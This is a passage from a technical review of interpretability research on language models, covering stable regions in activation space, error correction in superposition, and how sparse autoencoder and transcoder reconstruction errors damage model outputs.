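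A median curve can sharpen even if no single boundary does, if the jumps move to the same point on the path. Janiak and colleagues therefore also measured the steepest slope of each curve, which does not depend on where the jump is, and it increased too. This could be because more of the pairs cross a boundary or because the boundaries become narrower. To look at individual regions, they coloured each point in flat slices of activation space by how similar the model's output there was to its outputs for three real activations. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, areas of solid colour appeared and their edges narrowed, and in some slices a region seemed to split in two.

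The effect is weaker when the change happens later in the network. In the 28-layer Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, interpolating after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves, though a clear jump remained.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the response at the second-to-last layer because the last one is known to behave atypically, whereas Janiak and colleagues measured it after the last layer. This may explain why the Gemma results differ, although the two teams also used different perturbations.

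### Stable regions and linear pieces

Stable regions differ from the linear pieces that earlier research used to describe the complexity of neural networks. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off. All inputs with the same on-off pattern form one piece, also called a polytope, and the network is exactly linear within it.

Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with linear pieces in the smallest Qwen2 model, whose MLPs have 4,864 gates per layer. Between the two ends of a path, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, though the path typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions. They conclude that a stable region is much larger than a linear piece and contains many of them.

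But this count does not show where on the path the gates changed sign. If the earlier layers have already made the last layer's input almost constant within each region, most of its gates may change sign at the boundary itself. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), whose findings Nonaka builds on, found such a concentration in GPT-2 Large, where the number of neurons changing sign per unit of movement in the MLP's input rose only at the boundary. Counting sign changes in an early layer, where the input still moves evenly along the path, would be a better test of how many linear pieces a region contains. Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence on the size of regions as indirect.

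### The link to meaning

Janiak and colleagues also propose that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. They wrote three pairs of prompts with similar meanings, such as a sentence about a dusty book that ends in either "mist" or "dust", and three pairs with different meanings. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the pairs with different meanings gave curves with plateaus and a jump, while the similar pairs gave nearly straight lines. They take the straight lines to mean that both prompts in a pair lie in the same region.

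A straight line is weak evidence that two activations lie in the same region. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so two activations that are close together give a straight line wherever they are. The plot also divides by the total change in output, so it cannot show whether that change was small, as it should be within one region. In larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and different pairs was smaller.

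In a larger comparison, the last token mattered most. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, often "the" or a comma after unrelated text, while pairs with a slope above 10 had different last tokens. After a single layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mainly on that position's token. The comparison therefore shows that regions separate tokens. The evidence that they also separate meanings comes from the few pairs with different last tokens but similar meanings.

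Finlayson and colleagues provide better evidence by using whole languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved activations from English texts in the direction of the average Chinese activation. The path had two regions of low speed, and the model's most likely next token was English in one and Chinese in the other. They then used these regions for steering, choosing the strength for each activation so that it landed at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring region. On web text, 6.6% of next tokens were still non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength, tuned on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia itself, the figures were 10.6% and 11.2%. The improvement is small, but it shows that the position of the regions helps predict what the model will write.

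### Activations assembled from SAE features

If activations were just sums of independent features, any plausible combination of features should behave like a real activation. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small. They used an SAE to write each real activation after the first layer as a sum of about 21 features. They then replaced these features with others that are active about equally often, keeping the strengths the same. In a more careful version, they also matched the angles between the features.

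They then pushed real activations towards these synthetic ones and towards other targets, again changing only the last of ten tokens. The next table shows the length of the push at which the output changed fastest, and how far towards the target that was. A typical activation has a length of about 56.

| Target | Length of the push | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation from another text | 20.6 | 52% |
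| SAE reconstruction of such an activation | 20.7 | 53% |
| Features matched by frequency and angle | 21.7 | 56% |
| Features matched by frequency only | 24.8 | 57% |
| Random activation | 26.2 | 65% |

With real targets, the jump comes about halfway, as it would if the model treated the mixture as whichever text contributes more to it. With angle-matched activations as targets, the jump comes at nearly the same point. Heimersheim and Mendel had also seen earlier jumps towards real activations than towards random ones, but according to a later note in their post, baseline effects may explain much of this difference.

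In a separate test, Giglemiani and colleagues pushed the synthetic activations towards random activations and recorded the length of the push at which the L2 distance after the last layer reached 20. Real activations could be pushed furthest before reaching this distance. Synthetic activations with matched angles did no better than random points, and those matched only by frequency did worst. SAE reconstructions of real activations do have plateaus, so the synthetic activations did worse because of the choice of features, not because of SAE reconstruction error. Combinations of features that no text produces may therefore lack the protection of a stable region. The experiment covers only one layer of one small model, and the angles in the synthetic activations matched the real ones only roughly.

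### The layers and sublayers that create plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the part of the network that creates plateaus. They used the 36-layer GPT-2 Large and pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token. They moved from one prompt's activation to the other's by rotating the direction and changing the length evenly, because a straight path can pass through much shorter activations. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular activations of equal length has only 71% of that length.

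Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. Interpolating at an earlier layer had the same effect, because the changed activation then passed through more layers. With a fixed number of layers between the change and the measurement, plateaus appeared regardless of where those layers were in the network, though early layers sharpened them more than late ones.

To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, they froze the outputs of one type of sublayer throughout the network at their average over all steps of the path. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention outputs hardly changed them. In principle, attention could produce plateaus too, because errors hardly change the attention weights when one token's attention score is far above the others. The experiment also limits the role of attention, because only the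 last token changes and everything attention reads from earlier tokens stays the same. Errors that affect all tokens could give attention a larger role.

Normalization is not necessary for plateaus either. GPT-2 Large gave almost the same curves after its LayerNorm was replaced with a linear operation and the model was trained further. But this model had LayerNorm for most of its training, and one trained without it from the start might behave differently. In the ordinary model, the residual stream has a smaller norm near the boundary, which raises LayerNorm's gain there. Normalization may therefore sharpen a boundary without being its main cause.

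Finally, they computed the Jacobian of each MLP at every step of the path. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, spiked at the boundary, where the output also changed fastest. The spikes were wide in early layers and narrow in late ones. This narrowing is expected once earlier layers have pulled most points towards A or B, because few points are left near the boundary. This measure combines all input directions, so it does not show how strongly the MLP amplifies a change along the path.

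### One average for two behaviours

A simple model shows how the same layers can shrink one error and magnify another. Let u be the position on the path, with 0 for text A and 1 for text B, and let every layer change it to

u′ = u − sin(2πu) / (4π)

Each layer halves a small error near 0 or 1 and makes a small difference around 0.5 one and a half times as large. The positions develop as follows:

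| Start | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 layer | 0.053 | 0.224 | 0.425 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.776 | 0.947 |
| After 4 layers | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.271 | 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.957 | 0.993 |
| After 8 layers | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.5 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.9996 |

After eight layers, an error that moved the activation from 0 to 0.1 has almost disappeared, while the points 0.45 and 0.55, which also started 0.1 apart, are 0.93 apart. The average gain over the whole path is exactly 1 at every depth, because the two ends never move. In general, a network that must produce different outputs for A and B can make one part of the path flatter only by making another part steeper. If the output covers a tenth of its total distance over 80% of the path, its average gain on the remaining 20% is 4.5 times the average for the whole path.

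An average gain over many errors can mislead in the same way. If nine errors in ten stay inside a region and have a gain of 0.1, and the tenth crosses a boundary and has a gain of 5, the average gain is 0.59. From that average, a reader could conclude that errors fade, although one in ten grows fivefold. A Jacobian computed at a real activation would also miss the large error, because it describes only the inside of the region.

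Boundaries may also explain why the damage from direction errors levelled off in Pythia-410M. Once an error carries an activation into another region, the later layers pull it towards that region's outputs, so a larger error may change little. The errors in that experiment were large enough to cross boundaries, but nobody has checked whether they did.

In a real network, A and B also move apart in absolute terms. If their distance grows tenfold over the eight layers, all gains in the simple model grow tenfold. The error that started at 0.1 would still fade, to 4% of its original size. But if each layer reduced the relative error by only 10%, the absolute error would grow 4.3-fold while the plot still showed a flattening plateau. The curves from GPT-2 Large therefore show that errors inside a region have a lower gain than errors at its edge, but not that the gain inside is below 1.

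### Error correction or classification

Heimersheim and Mendel ran their experiment because superposition theory predicts that layers must remove the small unwanted overlaps between features. On this reading, plateaus result from error correction. A reader of their post objected that the same results would follow without superposition if a model behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions. Heimersheim agreed that the explanation need not involve superposition but maintained that it must include some form of error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel also allow for a more trivial explanation, that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike any that occurred in training.

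Ordinary classification would produce similar curves. A language model has to give different predictions after "very" and after "in", and its MLPs are made of neurons that switch on and off. Training such layers to separate real texts would make the output change sharply between the texts and little near each one. Shinkle and Heimersheim cite earlier work in which classification networks magnified the areas around their decision boundaries. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that plateaus may reflect general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns disturbed activations to a lower-dimensional surface where real activations lie.

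The strongest sign of active correction comes from the length of activations. Finlayson and colleagues found that many layers shorten synthetic activations, while real ones usually grow longer. This is unlikely to be chance, because a layer has to write against an activation to shorten it. After more layers, the synthetic activations grew at nearly the same rate as real ones, and Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the model moves them towards more natural areas. But the length of a whole activation does not show what happened to the error in it. In the simple model above, an activation that starts at 0.55 also ends up in a natural area, the one belonging to text B. This takes it further from its original value, and the model would continue the text fluently but differently.

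Both interpretations predict that errors inside a region have little effect, so the curves alone are not enough to tell which is right. The interpretations differ in which directions of error the model should suppress. Classification only requires the model to ignore changes that do not matter for the prediction, while error correction under superposition requires it to suppress mixtures of many features and still respond to a single one.

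The experiments also test an easier case than most errors that occur in practice. The prompts in the GPT-2 small, OLMo and Qwen2 experiments were about ten tokens long, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used five. In a workshop abstract, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), Janiak and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. Shinkle and Heimersheim chose their main examples because these showed plateaus, and also present a pair that does not. Above all, the teams that interpolated between prompts changed one token at one layer, usually an early one, so later layers had a correct context to draw on and many steps in which to pull the activation back. Rounding affects every token at every layer, and the errors it adds in the last few layers pass through too few MLPs for a plateau to form.

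## Computation in superposition: why errors should be removed, and a test in real models

Plateaus could come from error correction or from ordinary classification, and the interpolation curves fit both. The case for error correction rests on superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, that the model represents as a direction. In 1,600 dimensions, at most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to each other, so a model with more features than that has to let some of them overlap. Theorists have worked out how a network could compute accurately despite these overlaps, and their work predicts which errors the later layers should remove and which they should let through.

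### Interference

Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1 and the activation is the sum of the directions of all active features. A neuron can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The result should be 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not. But if the directions for "French" and "legal text" have a dot product of 0.1, an English contract gives a reading of 0.1 for French instead of 0, an error called interference.

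Random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/√d, which is ±0.025 for 1,600 dimensions. If 16 features are active, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference on any one reading is about 0.025 × √16 = 0.1. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general size as √(k/d) for k active features. A single reading that is off by 0.1 is easy to interpret, but in a model with a million features, some readings will be off by much more. If the interference is normally distributed, about 1,350 absent features have a reading above 0.3, and the highest reading is close to 0.5, halfway between absent and present.

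Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions the activation needs for a single layer to compute the AND of every pair of features without a mistake. For a million features with 16 active, their formulas give 2,400 to 4,200 dimensions, depending on the neurons' thresholds and how strictly mistakes are counted. These figures are rough because the formulas become exact only as the number of features grows.

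In a deep network, the errors of one layer also enter the next. One neuron can compute the AND of two features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If interference shifts both readings by 0.1, the output changes as follows:

| Features present | Correct output | Both readings 0.1 too high | Both readings 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
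| Both | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The neuron removes the error in some cases and doubles it in others. If the next layer adds another 0.1 of interference to readings that are already 0.2 too high, its neuron can output 0.6 for an absent combination. This is the worst case, where all errors have the same sign. Unrelated errors would grow by a factor of about 1.4 per layer instead of 2. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) notes that simply stacking such layers can make the error grow exponentially.

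### A layer that rounds the noise away

To fix this, they put an error-correction layer after every layer that computes. They assume that features are either on or off, that at most s of the m features are on at once, and that every feature can be read to within ε of its true value.

The correction layer assigns each feature at random to about √(d/s) of its d neurons, with a random sign for each assignment. It reads each feature, multiplies the reading by each assigned neuron's sign, and adds the result to that neuron. Each neuron then applies a staircase function, which returns the nearest integer between −2 and 2 whenever the total is within 1/3 of it. If the noise in every neuron stays below 1/3, the staircase removes it completely, and the output is a clean sum of the patterns of the active features. These new patterns also overlap, so the next reading has interference of about √(s/d),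 apart from logarithmic factors. This interference doesn't depend on the size of the old error, as long as that error was within the tolerance.

A neuron receives readings from about m/√(sd) features. Their errors have random signs, so the noise in the neuron is about

ε × √(m/√(sd))

and has to stay below 1/3. If ε is the √(s/d) that the previous correction layer left behind, this limits m to roughly d^1.5/√s, again apart from constants and logarithms. A network can therefore compute with more features than it has dimensions, but only up to about the power 1.5.

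The construction leaves little margin for noise at the width of real models. With 4,096 dimensions, 8,192 features and 4 of them active, each neuron receives 64 readings with errors of about 0.03. These errors combine into noise of about 0.25, and 18% of the neurons fall outside the flat parts of the staircase. With a million dimensions and two million features, the noise is 0.06, and fewer than one neuron in a million falls outside them. The theorem describes the limit of very wide networks, which Hänni and colleagues list as one of its limitations.

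Too many active features also cause mistakes. If three of them share a neuron with the same sign, the correct total is 3, but the staircase ends at 2, so the rounding creates an error. Such collisions are rare when s is below about the cube root of d.

The proof covers networks without skip connections, in which each layer's output replaces its input. In a transformer, the noisy activation stays in the residual stream, so a correcting block would have to write an output that cancels the error.

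### Thresholding each value back to 0 or 1

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a construction that computes any chosen set of pairwise ANDs exactly. The number of neurons it needs per layer grows like the square root of the number of outputs, times a logarithm. Adler and Shavit also prove that no construction of this type can do much better.

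To remove the noise, they pass each neuron's value x through two further steps:

y = ReLU(x − 1/4)

z = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y)

Adler and Shavit describe this as sending values below 1/2 to 0 and all others to 1. The formula does so exactly only if the intended zeros are at most 1/4 and the intended ones at least 3/4. In between, it gives 2x − 1/2, which doubles the distance from 1/2. Repeated passes have the following effect:

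| Value | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Inside the tolerance the gain is 0, so no error passes to the next layer and small errors don't add up, however many layers there are. Between 1/4 and 3/4 the gain is 2, so an intended zero that has passed the midpoint, for example by reaching 0.55, grows to exactly 1 over the following layers. Nothing in the activation then distinguishes it from a feature that is really there.

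The tolerance has to cover interference and outside errors together. If interference takes up 0.2, a rounding error of more than 0.05 can break the guarantee. Adler and Shavit can make the interference as small as they like by widening the network by a constant factor, which could leave more room for other errors.

Their guarantee holds for every permitted input, because they can test a finished network on all pairs of active features and draw new random weights if it fails. But the basic version permits only two active features. Allowing v active features multiplies the required number of neurons by about v × 2^v, times a logarithm. A sparse autoencoder found about 21 active features in a typical GPT-2 small activation, and for v = 21, v × 2^v is 44 million.

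Both proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Adler and Shavit report that a follow-up study with Alistarh (2025) found one of their techniques in small trained networks. However, that technique, which gives each AND its own pattern of neurons, is separate from the thresholding.

### Rotating an activation until the plateau breaks

Researchers can test one prediction of the theory without knowing a model's weights. In the example with 16 active features in 1,600 dimensions, the activation has a length of about 4. A random error of the same length shifts a typical reading by only 0.1. An error of length 1 along one feature's direction shifts that feature's reading by 1, which is the difference between absent and present. A network that removes interference should therefore resist large errors in unrelated directions and respond to much smaller ones along a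 feature. Hänni and colleagues regard the plateaus in GPT-2 small as weak evidence for such a mechanism.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the directional part of the prediction. They rotated the layer 2 residual stream at the last token of 30 short web texts by an angle α towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded the median L2 change at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest change that the less effective direction could cause.

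They compared single directions with mixtures of two. Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these, for 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages, and kept the 318 pairs whose cosine similarity was below 0.1. Steering Gemma-2-9B along the wealth and gender directions together produced text about a poor woman, so the mixtures have a recognizable effect.

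### The exponent p

A rotation by α moves the activation sideways by sin α times its length. Let t₁ and t₂ be the values of sin α at which two perpendicular directions break the plateau on their own. A mixture with shares cos φ and sin φ then breaks it at the value t for which

(t cos φ / t₁)^p + (t sin φ / t₂)^p = 1

This equation describes a superellipse. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, or a circle if both directions are equally sensitive. As p grows, the curve bulges outwards and approaches a rectangle, where each direction has its own threshold regardless of the other. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the breaking angle at many values of φ and chose the p that fitted best.

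For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, and the equation simplifies to

t / t₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2 this factor is 1, so the mixture breaks the plateau at the same point as either direction alone. With p = 2.4, the value of p for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the factor is 1.06, so if each direction alone needs a rotation of 30°, the mixture needs 32°. The largest possible factor is 1.41, for a rectangle.

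The baseline is p = 2 because a linear response to an error δ has squared size δᵀJᵀJδ, where J is the Jacobian. The errors that cause a response of a given size then form an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid in 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 axes, so a linear response cannot be more sensitive to each of 10,000 features than to their mixtures. A network that corrects errors in superposition needs this greater sensitivity to individual features, which requires an exponent above 2.

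The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| Most active SAE features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
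| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

MELBO, a method Mack and Turner published in 2024, searches for the direction that changes a later layer most when added. The last three rows are controls. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

The contrastive result also held in the other five models tested, and when the team changed the layers, threshold, measure or source of the texts. The mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation. When the team gradually turned 40 of the contrastive pairs towards random directions, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

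To check the method, they applied it to a small artificial network that removes noise from features in superposition, with 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many features. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. When they tilted the directions to a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones, the exponent dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6. They conclude that the exponent for a language model's true features may be well above the measured 2.3, since contrastive directions probably don't match these features exactly. This is plausible, but it assumes that misalignment has the same effect in a language model as in a two-layer network with random weights.

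### The size of the effect

An extra push of 3–5% is small compared with the other differences between directions. The most effective direction caused up to 70 times as much KL divergence as the least effective one. An error's direction therefore predicts its damage far better than p does.

The effect could be larger for rounding errors and other noise that affects thousands of directions at once, but the exponent for pairs can't be used to calculate how well a model resists them. If the formula held for N equally sensitive directions, an even mixture would need N^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push of a single one, or about 1.6 times for a thousand directions and p = 2.3. In the artificial network with 8,192 features and an exponent of 2.9, the formula predicts that a random direction needs about four times the push of a single feature, but the measured ratio was only 1.4.

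### Other ways to get an exponent above 2

A network without superposition can also have an exponent above 2. Suppose two perpendicular features each have their own neuron, which outputs ReLU(x − 0.5), and the response is the L2 length of the two outputs. For the response to reach 0.5, a push along one feature must have length 1, while an even mixture must have length 1.21, which corresponds to p = 4.4. This network has two features in two dimensions, so there is no interference to correct. The exponent measures whether the network applies separate thresholds to separate directions, and ordinary classification may do so too. An exponent above 2 would point to superposition if more directions than dimensions had it, but 33 contrastive directions are far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in these models.

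A linear network can also produce this result. If two directions cause responses that partly oppose each other, their mixture has a smaller effect and needs a longer push. A cosine of −0.11 between the responses is enough to make the push 6% longer, as an exponent of 2.4 does. The resulting curve is a tilted ellipse that differs from the superellipse by at most about 1%. The measurements typically deviated from the fitted curves by up to 2%, so the good fits do not rule this out. The controls make it less likely, because responses that oppose each other by chance should be balanced by responses that reinforce each other, so the candidate directions in particular would need some reason to oppose each other. The sweeps covered only mixtures with positive shares of both directions. Reversing one direction would reverse the sign of the cosine, so an exponent that stayed above 2 would exclude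 this explanation.

MELBO selects directions for their large effect, so a mixture of two of them is likely to have a smaller effect, whether or not the model treats them as features. MELBO's exponent is therefore weak evidence, and the lower end of its interval is only just above 2. The contrastive directions and SAE features are found from the activations, without using how later layers respond, so the selection doesn't itself produce an exponent above 2.

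But contrastive directions also differ from the controls because they point from one kind of real text towards another, for example from English to French, and a stable region for the second kind may lie in that direction. An average of differences between random texts doesn't point towards any particular kind of text. A model that only separates the texts it saw in training could therefore react sooner to a pure contrastive direction than to a mixture. This would give an exponent above 2 even if the model doesn't correct interference.

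Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider an exponent p above 2 necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions that maximize p, and some of those they found had a high p but did not otherwise behave like features.

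## Errors from sparse reconstructions, at one layer and at many

If later layers suppress errors in unrelated directions but respond to errors along features, the damage from a reconstruction error depends on the error's direction as well as its size. An SAE may miss a feature entirely, in which case its error points along that feature. Researchers measure the damage by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and running the rest of the model. They have done this at single layers and at all layers at once, where earlier reconstructions alter the input to later ones.

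### SAE errors and random errors of equal length

SAE training minimizes the squared length of the error plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. Gurnee (2024), cited in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), tested whether the length of an error is a good guide to its effect. The test used GPT-2 small and residual-stream SAEs with 24,576 features, 32 times the number of dimensions. For two million tokens, Gurnee replaced the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence of the output from the original. For comparison, Gurnee also moved each activation in a random direction, as far as the reconstruction had moved it.

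The reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random changes, depending on the layer, and the loss about 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution shifted, so a few extreme tokens do not explain the gap. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, an SAE error raised it about as much as a random error 1.5 to 2.1 times as large.

Differences in activation length do not fully explain the gap, which remained when Gurnee repeated the comparison with corrected lengths. A random error is almost perpendicular to the activation and lengthens it, while SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, partly because the sparsity penalty pushes feature strengths down. For example, if an activation has length 50 and the error has length 15, a random error lengthens the activation to about 52.2. If the SAE error is perpendicular to the reconstruction,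 as in a least-squares fit, the reconstruction has length 47.7.

Another possible cause is that SAE errors are correlated between tokens. An attention head that averages over many tokens mostly cancels random errors, which are unrelated to each other, but it would preserve SAE errors that share a direction. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, the 32nd, in 16,000 contexts and measured the output over the next 16 tokens. All effects were smaller, but the SAE error still had more than twice the effect of the random error at tokens 32 and 33, except at token 33 when the replacement was at layer 11, the model's last layer.

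The gap between the effects of SAE errors and random errors varies widely between tokens. Gurnee drew 500 random errors for each of several tokens at layer 6 and compared their effects with that of the SAE error. Many SAE errors had effects within the range of the random ones, and many others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the effect was only 0.9 to 1.7 times that of random errors. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there because replacing one attention output changes much less than replacing the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier layers have written.

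### A baseline from real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) and Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replied by replacing the random-direction baseline with the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappears with this baseline.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, whereas a random error is spread evenly across all of them. Suppose that the activations of GPT-2 small vary mainly along 20 of its 768 dimensions, and that later layers respond only to those 20. A random error would have about 2.6% of its squared length in those dimensions. If the difference between two real activations had 50% there, it would cause about 19 times as much KL divergence as a random error of the same length. An SAE error with 10% there would cause 3.8 times as much, which is within the range that Gurnee measured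 but still much less than the difference between two activations would cause.

The reply removes the reason to call SAE errors abnormal, but the errors cause the same KL divergence whichever baseline they are compared with. Matching the new baseline also doesn't show that the SAE has found the right features. The difference between two activations consists of features that are active in one text but not the other, and when an SAE misses real features, its errors consist of real features too.

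The baseline should depend on the question. Isotropic noise (noise of equal strength in all directions) is a fair baseline for testing whether later layers absorb SAE errors as well as they absorb noise, and Gurnee found that they do not. The plateaus in the interpolation experiments do not protect against an SAE error if the later layers use the part of the activation that the SAE missed. Testing whether SAE errors are unusual requires a baseline of errors that resemble activations.

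### The predictable part of an SAE's error

Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear map can predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation. They used 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. They fitted the map on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, typically about half. A similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance of the error's squared length.

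An error that a linear map can predict from the activation is systematic. If an SAE always left out the same ten directions, its error would be the part of the activation that lies in those directions, and a linear map could predict it perfectly. A linear map could also predict the error perfectly if every reconstruction were 5% too short, but Engels and colleagues checked that their map does not mainly reverse shrinkage. They conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Adding the predicted error back makes the reconstruction more accurate, but it does not help to interpret these subspaces, because the map takes the whole activation as input and does not break the missing part down into features.

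In the middle layers, the unpredictable part, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew by orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active features per token stayed the same. Larger SAEs reduced only the predictable part. If this trend continues, each reconstruction will leave some error however large the SAE is. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their target less accurately and found less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable error.

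Despite their differences, the two kinds of error both raised the loss in proportion to their size when Engels and colleagues inserted each into the model separately. Among the errors of one SAE, size therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to damage, but it is misleading when comparing SAE errors with random ones.

Systematic errors matter most when a model contains several reconstructions, especially if the errors occur at the same tokens. Small and large SAEs reconstruct largely the same tokens poorly, and Gurnee found a similar overlap between layers. Errors at several layers may therefore accumulate on the same tokens.

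Whether these errors also add up across layers depends on what the reconstruction replaces. An SAE on the residual stream replaces the whole stream. If SAEs at two neighbouring layers drop the same ten directions, the second removes little more, unless the layer between them has written to those directions again. A transcoder replaces only the output of an MLP, and the skip path carries the transcoder's error forward. If transcoders at ten layers make the same error, all ten errors add up in the stream.

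### Three ways to run a model with replaced MLPs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to measure the damage from replacing MLPs with transcoders. Single-layer evaluation replaces one MLP at a time. Clean-input evaluation replaces all MLPs at once, but each transcoder reads the residual stream from the original model. Error-propagating evaluation also replaces all MLPs, but each transcoder reads the altered stream, which includes the errors of all earlier transcoders.

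The error recursion from the beginning shows what separates them. Let Tₖ be the transcoder for layer k, xₖ the original input of its MLP and δₖ₋₁ the error already in the stream. Leaving out attention, the error after the layer is

δₖ = δₖ₋₁ + [Tₖ(xₖ + δₖ₋₁) − Tₖ(xₖ)] + εₖ

where εₖ = Tₖ(xₖ) − MLPₖ(xₖ) is the fresh error that the transcoder makes even on a perfect input. The expression in brackets is its response to the error that it receives. In clean-input evaluation the brackets are zero, so the fresh errors only add up. In error-propagating evaluation, they can also grow or shrink through the responses.

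Suppose a model has four layers, each transcoder makes a fresh error of size 1, and all errors point in the same direction. Suppose also that the original MLPs do not respond to them. The final error is then:

| Evaluation | Transcoders ignore errors | Response adds 30% of the error | Response removes 30% of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean-input | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Error-propagating | 4 | 6.2 | 2.5 |

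Comparing single-layer with clean-input evaluation shows how the errors add up, and comparing clean-input with error-propagating evaluation shows how they compound. If the transcoders imitated every MLP accurately, all three evaluations would give similar results. A gap between them does not by itself show that a transcoder responds wrongly, because the original MLP might amplify the same error. Showing that requires comparing the transcoder's response with the response of the MLP it replaces.

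### What training on passed-on errors changes

Bushnaq and colleagues made the comparison in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained one set of transcoders with clean inputs, a second with errors passed on, and a third one layer at a time. All three sets had an end-to-end objective, so training minimized the KL divergence of the model's final output rather than the local error at each MLP. The sparsity setting allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features per token and layer.

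The original model has a loss of 2.71. The per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, increased it as follows:

| Training | Increase in the same kind of evaluation | Increase in a different evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors passed on |
| Errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

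A loss increase of 0.18 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 5.6%, while an increase of 3 lowers it to 0.3%. Transcoders trained on clean inputs therefore do little damage when their inputs are clean, but severe damage when their inputs contain errors from other transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

The transcoders trained one layer at a time behave much more like the simple additive case. If the loss rises with the square of a small error, four unrelated errors of equal size should do four times the damage of one, and four errors in the same direction should do sixteen times. For these transcoders, that gives 0.52 to 0.76 for unrelated errors and about 2.1 to 3.0 for errors in the same direction. The measured damage is 0.56 to 0.99, which fits unrelated errors with some extra growth. This estimate is rough because the ranges cover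 several sparsity settings and the single-layer figure is an average over layers.

Training transcoders with errors passed on reduces the increase in error-propagating evaluation from around 3 to as little as 0.32. But these transcoders fail on clean inputs, where an accurate imitation of the MLP should do best. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that each transcoder has learned both to imitate its MLP and to compensate for the systematic errors of earlier transcoders.

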